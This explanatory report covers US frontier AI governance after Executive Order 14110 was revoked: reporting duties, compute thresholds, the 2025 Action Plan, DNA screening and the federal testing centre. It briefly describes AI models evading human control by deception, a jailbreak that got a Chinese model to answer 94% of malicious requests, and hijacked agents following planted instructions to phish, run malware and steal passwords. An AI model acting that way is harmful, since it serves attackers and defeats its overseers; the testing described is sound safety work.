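# US frontier AI governance since the rescission of Executive Order 14110

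## What Executive Order 14110 required and what its rescission ended

Frontier AI governance in the United States consists of the statutes, executive orders, agency rules and voluntary arrangements that federal and state authorities use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. From October 2023 to January 2025 it centred on Executive Order 14110, in which President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to make the developers of such models report to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A looser set of measures has since replaced it, including federal testing by agreement with developers, export controls, and statutes in California and New York.

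A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its day. Because that standard keeps rising, lawmakers who need a fixed test usually rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI model causes mass casualties or very large damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, making a large cyberattack possible, or escaping the control of the people who run it. Most AI policy concerns other things, such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, and Biden's order covered those too. The order fills 36 pages of the *Federal Register*, and section 4.2, the part that dealt most directly with catastrophic risk, takes up about two of them.

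### Orders, statutes and regulations

A statute is a law that Congress passes, and it normally stays in force until Congress repeals it. A regulation is a binding rule that a federal agency writes under a power that a statute gives it, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A new administration has to go through much the same procedure to undo a finished regulation. An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote or comment period, and the next president can cancel it with another signature. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* notes that an order has the force of law only where it rests on a power the president already holds.

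To require companies to report, Biden therefore needed a statute that already let the government demand information from them. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles now in effect: Title I lets the president require companies to put government contracts first, Title III lets him finance industrial capacity, and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers.

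Section 4.2 invokes the Act without naming a provision. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that the main provision invoked was section 705, in Title VII. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had already delegated that power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994.

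### Who had to report, and what

The order's own term for the models in question was "dual-use foundation model", where "dual-use" means of both civilian and military value. The *Federal Register* text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), trained on broad data, usable in many contexts, and able to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

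- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

A model also counted if it could easily be modified to do these things. Safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities did not exempt a model. This matters because safeguards can fail, and anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters, stored as a file) can often remove them.

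Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first applied to companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to do so. They had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the weights physically and digitally. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and any steps they had taken in response.

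The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on the acquisition and use of biological weapons by non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not explicitly require companies to run tests, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risk had no biological results to report. Nor did it explicitly require companies to fix problems that tests revealed or to wait for permission before training or releasing a model.

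The second duty required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Under a separate scheme in subsections (c) to (e), American companies that rent out computing power were to report when a foreign person used it to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden based this scheme on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers during a declared national emergency. An emergency over foreign cyberattacks had been in force since 2015. The difference in legal basis had consequences after the revocation.

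### The compute thresholds

A definition built on dangerous abilities has a practical flaw: a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and section 4.2 was meant to give the government notice beforehand. The order therefore told Commerce to write technical conditions that would decide which models and clusters counted, and it supplied interim numbers until Commerce did so. The duty applied to

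- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications);
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

These are compute thresholds: amounts of computation above which a legal duty begins. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Together they could in theory perform 10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 35% utilisation the cluster performs 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a second, and the time it needs to reach the first threshold is

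10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days.

With 10,000 of the same chips the run would take eleven months, which explains why the duty applied to so few companies. The larger cluster is also exactly at the hardware threshold, which is based on theoretical capacity regardless of utilisation. Its owner would have had to report the machines even if they never trained a model. The larger cluster would pass the threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, in about 48 minutes. That threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a far smaller size than a general one.

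A developer must plan and pay for training compute in advance, so both the company and the government can know early whether the duty applies. But compute is a poor measure of danger. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can reach the same ability with fewer operations and fall below the threshold, while a large but harmless model stays above it. To address this, Biden's order required Commerce to revise the conditions regularly, though BIS had not changed the figure for training runs by the time of the revocation. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations.

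### What companies reported, and the rule that never took effect

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose. The Commerce Department announced on social media that reporting had begun, but according to LawAI it had released no further details by July 2024.

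The best account of what happened next is the regulation BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey, and it distinguished companies that had answered in full from those that had not. It did not name the respondents, say how many there were or report any findings. Section 705 forbids publishing such answers unless the president finds that keeping them secret would harm the national defence, so the public cannot judge what the government learned. BIS also estimated that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so most of the answers probably concerned plans and security measures.

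The proposal would have turned a single survey into regular reporting. A company, university or individual in the United States, or a foreign branch of an American company, would have had to report to BIS every quarter if it was training a model above 10^26 operations, acquiring a qualifying cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in section 4.2 and any other matter bearing on safety, reliability or national security. Respondents would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to clarify one. A respondent with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

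BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, raising the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The second change would have brought in clusters spread over several linked sites. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

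### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's acts. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) later put the total at 78. The list in the Federal Register (2025) places the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section of Executive Order 14148 condemns diversity programmes, border policy and what it calls climate extremism, but does not mention AI. A separate order later that week gave the reasons for the change in AI policy. Executive Order 14148 also directed two White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under the cancelled orders, and it did not affect agencies' statutory authority.

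The rescission ended the president's instruction to Commerce and the interim thresholds. The proposed reporting rule lost its mandate, and it was also stalled because Trump had ordered agencies the same day to stop work on unfinished regulations. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, published by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the freeze also covered the cloud-reporting rule, which Commerce had proposed in January 2024 and never completed.

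Other parts of the order rested on legal authority that the rescission left in place. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a statute, and Executive Order 13603, which delegates it to Commerce, was not among the revoked orders. BIS could legally have sent the same companies another survey the day after the rescission. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, the date Congress had last set. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 to extend them to 2031. The administration has continued to use the Act, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported a new use for fuel production in October 2026.

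The legal basis for the cloud rule also survived. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, which the government printed as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported the revocation and confirmed that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks remained in effect. Commerce could therefore have revived the cloud rule without a new emergency declaration.

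The revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, the main federal tester of frontier models. The Commerce Department had founded the institute under its existing powers, and both Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Conference Board, a business research group, noted at the time that its legal foundation was separate from the order. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), written the day after the revocation, therefore went too far in describing it as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. The institute lost political backing, but its staff carried on until the new administration decided what to do with it.

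Documents that agencies had finished, such as NIST's profile of the risks of generative AI, remained available. The law firm Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that two other Biden orders, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity, were still in effect two days after the rescission. It expected trouble for two White House budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and Trump soon gave that office 60 days to revise them.

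The revocation ended the reporting requirement but left in place the legal authority behind it. For catastrophic risk, the practical effect was that the government lost advance notice, because no other federal rule required a company to tell it before training a model of unprecedented size.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics of section 4.2 first attacked its legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, stressed that Biden had drawn his authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law. Others argued that the act concerns production and cannot be used to restrict an industry, and that AI is not a national emergency.

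LawAI's memo judged both of those arguments legally dubious, and the text of the law supports that view. Section 4.2 required companies to file reports but did not restrict what they could train or release. Section 705 is a power to collect information, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The wording that BIS quoted in 2024 does not require an emergency, and BIS had surveyed industries in peacetime for decades.

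BIS gave four reasons of its own for the link to defence. The armed forces and their suppliers will need these models, so the government must know who is building them. Military products that contain the models must work reliably. The models must withstand enemy tampering. The government must also prepare for hostile states or terrorists who use such models to develop weapons. The first three reasons fit the Act well because they concern the quality and supply of something the military will buy. The fourth, the only one about catastrophic risk as such, fits less well. BIS had to argue that test results on biological weapons would help it decide whether to invest in defensive industry, which is true but was hardly the main reason for wanting them.

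LawAI took the objection about duration more seriously. Earlier surveys covered an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports that would continue indefinitely. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even ordinary peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who run businesses. His remark is not legally binding, but LawAI took it as a sign that the 2023 use of the Act was aggressive by historical standards and raised a real question of executive overreach.

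A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges refuse to read vast powers into vague statutes. The doctrine would probably have done little to weaken a requirement that at most 15 companies answer questions, but it would be a far more serious obstacle to a licensing system built on the same Act. LawAI thought that full federal oversight of frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation.

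In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because it would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, inferred in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Hegseth had in mind Title I, the power to compel contracts. He called this an enormous escalation from the reporting duty, which Republicans had criticised as overreach. He also thought Biden's use of the Act made it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

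Critics also thought the order would stifle innovation, a concern The Conference Board cited when it explained the repeal. This objection is weak against section 4.2. BIS estimated the burden at two months of one person's work, which would be small for companies that spend enormous sums on computing even if the true figure were several times larger. The objection is stronger against the rest of the order, which had dozens of agencies work on guidance for hiring, housing, health care and other fields where much smaller companies operate.

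People worried about catastrophic risk had reason to find section 4.2 too weak, because it gave officials information but no new power to act on it. If a company had reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, nothing in the section would have let the government delay the release. The section's defenders could answer that the government has to know which models exist before it can regulate them, and that a president acting without Congress could hardly have gone further.

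## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the case for deregulation

Trump gave his reasons three days after the revocation, in Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025. The order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with that policy. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, and grant any exemptions the law allowed until they had finished. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

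In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump later credited Executive Order 14179 with revoking Executive Order 14110, but the US Code notes on the legal database CounselStack attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14148.

### What kind of document the plan is

The White House published the advisers' work on 23 July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*, under the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. Its 23 pages of text are divided into three pillars. The innovation pillar covers the removal of regulations, support for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), worker training, and the use of AI by the government and the armed forces. The infrastructure pillar covers permits for data centres, the electricity grid and chip factories. The third pillar, on diplomacy and security,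 covers selling American AI abroad and keeping advanced chips from rivals. Items that bear on catastrophic risk appear in all three pillars and fill about four pages in total.

The plan gives a short explanation and a list of "recommended policy actions", many of which name a lead agency, under each of 30 headings. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations, while GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* puts the number at more than 90. The total depends on the counting method, and one item, on building national-security evaluations, appears word for word under two headings.

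None of these recommendations has legal force of its own. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government. Agencies can act at once on recommendations they already have the power and money to carry out. Some recommendations need a presidential order, and Trump signed orders on data-centre permits and AI exports on the day the plan came out. Others need Congress. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January hearing with Kratsios, lists the plan among the materials for a future bill. The government can also make following a recommendation a condition of receiving federal money. Among the safety items, it has done this most fully with the screening of DNA orders.

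The most thorough record of what followed is the audit in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers events up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed seven recommendations, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine, but it could not verify any action on the remaining 33 from public evidence. To count as complete, a recommendation needed only a public administrative output from an agency, such as a guideline or a purchasing scheme. The audit found that agencies did best where issuing a document was enough, and less well where success depended on construction, appropriations or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

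### Testing models and understanding them

The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also argued that because American models lead the world, testing them would show what dangerous capabilities adversaries will soon possess. It recommended that the testing centre, by then called CAISI, evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers and examine foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities.

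CAISI has done a good deal of this. The Wilson Center lists published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, also Chinese. The auditors could not find public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. A larger gap is that the plan includes no step to take if a test shows that an American model could help someone build a weapon.

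The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommended a research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a model's behaviour within set bounds) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attempts to make a model fail). It justified the programme on military grounds, arguing that commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The same research would also help with loss of control, whatever the motive for it.

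The work has been slow to start. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation announced the programme ten months after the plan, in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). They had gathered frontier companies and AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges for university teams. In the accompanying report, DARPA (2026) traced the programme to the plan's recommendation and promised to complement rather than duplicate commercial research. In late August, thirteen months after the plan, the web page of the programme's forum, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes.

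### Screening DNA orders

AI may help someone design a dangerous virus, but they still need the physical DNA. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to specification, or print it on a benchtop synthesiser. Screening means checking each order against the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. Screening is one of the few safeguards that would still work if an AI model's own safeguards failed.

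Biden's AI order led to an April 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes it, researchers with federal life-sciences grants could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, and suppliers attested to their own compliance. In May 2025 Trump ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and in July the action plan recommended enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". No new framework had been made public by June 2026, over 400 days after Trump's order, when Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to OSTP to ask whether one existed.

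The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a tool that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with narrow exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full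 effect in October 2027.

This is the plan's clearest success on catastrophic risk, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, gives the objections of several American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that a malicious buyer could split an order into pieces too short to screen and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Endy and Esvelt nonetheless welcomed the policy. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address mandatory screening, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every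 supplier.

The August audit also found no channel through which suppliers could warn one another about suspicious customers, which was the plan's other biosecurity proposal. The November policy requires reports to federal authorities such as the FBI, which is useful but does not alert other suppliers when one turns a buyer away. A separate July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life-sciences research also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

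### Incidents and the security of data centres

The White House proposed adding AI to existing procedures for responding to cyberattacks. It wanted the government's response playbooks to cover AI systems and the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in several industries already use such centres to exchange warnings about attacks. The proposal covers failures and attacks that affect critical services, but it would not require developers to report dangerous behaviour by their own models.

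In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that talks on the AI information-sharing centre were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the same audience the administration wanted "to get that relationship right".

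Companies have legal reasons to be wary of sharing information, because a firm that admits a weakness may expose itself to lawsuits or regulators. A 2015 law protects firms that share threat data, but Congress has kept it in force through short extensions, including one to 30 January 2026 and another, in a House spending package, to 30 September (FDD, 2026). In mid-2026 CISA created a new forum for operators of critical infrastructure, which *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes as a way to expand information sharing. Its charter omits the liability protection that companies had valued most in its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An AI centre would also need companies to disclose weaknesses, and they would be reluctant for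 the same reasons.

The White House recommended technical standards for data centres that could resist the most capable foreign states. NIST has published a first draft, SP 800-239, which analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. The Wilson Center counts it as an intermediate output. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing and to form security partnerships with companies.

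The plan's heading for these standards limits them to data centres for "military and intelligence community usage". The plan offers commercial developers, who hold the weights of the most capable models, only collaboration with the government against hackers and insider threats. Biden's order had at least required them to report how they protected the weights.

### The argument for deregulation

Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case for deregulation at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: American AI as the world's gold standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias, and growth that favours workers. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson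 and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to limit AI's risks. Hodges (2025), a supportive commentator, noted Vance's caveat in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that a focus on opportunity did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

Competition with China is the administration's main argument for deregulation. The action plan starts from the premise that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. When the plan came out, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in a statement from the White House (2025). If that premise is right, a rule that delays American developers weakens national security as well as costing money.

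The strength of the competition argument against regulation depends on the rule. A licence that took months to obtain would give rivals time to catch up, but the reporting duty that Trump cancelled involved no waiting and very little work. Staying ahead also requires protecting models from theft. A state that copies the weights of a leading model gets it without paying for the training, so the competition argument supports strict security rules for developers, which the plan lacks, as strongly as it opposes slow licensing.

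The second argument for deregulation is the cost of compliance. Vance argued, in a passage the plan quotes, that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. This reasoning is sound for rules that apply to everyone, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over far more revenue than a start-up can. It has little bearing on rules that apply only above a high compute threshold, because a start-up would need enormous funds to cross it.

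The lack of a rule can also favour careless firms when safety costs money and the customer gains nothing from it. According to NTI, the preamble to the administration's own DNA policy acknowledges that responsible suppliers have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. This helps to explain the open letter announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening. Vance's suspicion of incumbents still has some merit, since a costly rule could shut out small DNA makers, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists capture of the regulator by industry among the policy's risks. But it is harder to see what the AI companies would gain commercially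 from a rule on DNA.

The remaining argument for deregulation is that the feared harms are speculative. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech for choosing "permissionless innovation" over the precautionary principle. Permissionless innovation lets people build freely and leaves the law to deal with harms as they appear, while the precautionary principle has regulators act on plausible dangers before anyone has proved them. Deregulators can fairly argue that rules written too early are likely to target the wrong thing, and the compute threshold is already an imperfect proxy for danger.

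But someone has to gather the evidence that would show whether a harm is speculative, and Biden's reporting requirement was a low-burden way to do that. Waiting for harm to appear is also a poor approach to pandemics, because the first one may be catastrophic. The administration's own view changed too. Five months after the Paris speech, it recommended testing for these dangers. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards on one of the company's newest models, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to that model.

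### Where the plan stops short

The plan's voluntary steps do not bind AI developers, and a company that refused to let CAISI test its model would face no penalty. Cooperation can still help the government build the testing expertise it would need to enforce any safety rule. The White House also suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which could in time give test results some legal weight. But it concluded that self-certification was inadequate for DNA suppliers and called for verification and enforcement, which undercuts its reliance on goodwill from AI developers. It did not explain why developers of models that might help design a pathogen should face a lighter standard than the firms that would sell the DNA.

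The plan also gave no agency the power to stop a release, though a set of recommendations cannot create a legal power, and Biden's order did not contain one either. For open-weight models, the plan left the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer" and recommended federal support, even though a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The White House could, however, have asked Congress for that power. In March 2026 it sent Congress a legislative framework on AI. The Wilson Center's summary lists requests on child protection, data centres, workforce training and a national standard that would override some state laws, but none for authority to delay a dangerous model. When the administration decided three months later that it had to restrict one, it resorted to export controls, which are designed to limit foreign access to goods and technology.

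## The federal AI testing centre under three names

The action plan relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST, to test frontier models. The Commerce Department founded the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names, its staff have needed American developers' consent to test unreleased models. They cannot demand a model or stop a company from releasing one.

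### From agreement to test

In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. The staff test each model and send their findings to its developer, which decides what to change. They sometimes also publish the results.

AISI first used this access jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release, and published the results in November and December 2024. They measured what each model could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared it with older models. They did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

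Three more companies have since signed. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that CAISI announced the agreements on 5 May 2026. In 2026 CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to NIST, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI for government purchases under the memorandum. This could help close the gap the Wilson Center found between the centre's results and agencies' purchases.

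The agreements let testers use models with their safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add separate filters that block such requests or the answers to them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the abilities of three American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, measured with the filters off. With the filters on, the test would have measured a mixture of ability and refusal. Ability is what matters for catastrophic risk, because an attacker may find a way around the filters. The models' trained refusals stayed in place, so even these scores may understate what the models could do.

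### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and his promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department also published a list of tasks for the office, which shows its aims more precisely.

Much of the old work survived. CAISI stayed in NIST, kept making voluntary agreements with developers, and was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's officials had worried about these risks too, but the list omits the evasion of human control, which Executive Order 14110 had named. Because the list only gives examples, CAISI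 could still study that risk.

The new tasks concerned competition with other countries. CAISI was to compare American models with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign models, and check them for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and foreign influence. It was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Lobbying against other countries' safety rules will make it harder for CAISI to persuade their governments that its testing is neutral.

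Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said that Congress now had to give the centre enough resources and authority. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a year later NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a related group of outside organisations, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which became the NIST AI Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

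### The renaming to CAISSI

The third name, CAISSI, followed the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. NIST last modified its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, within two weeks of the order, which almost certainly prompted the change.

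The renaming changed little else. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions are also the same for now. "Super intelligence" in the centre's name therefore covers ordinary commercial AI, though AI researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people.

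### What the testers found in Chinese models

CAISI's main published evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026 were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The reason was partly political, because the action plan called for these evaluations. It was also practical, because these companies release their models' weights, so CAISI can usually download a model and run it on its own servers without an agreement with the developer.

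The evaluation of DeepSeek came first, on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger:

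- With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times likelier than agents built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their path. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

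CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use on average.

CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi solved 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. The testers also measured censorship in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

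### How CAISI turns scores into a lag

By 2026 CAISI wanted one figure for the distance between the two countries. It borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

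A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, giving equal weight to each of five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then convert the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

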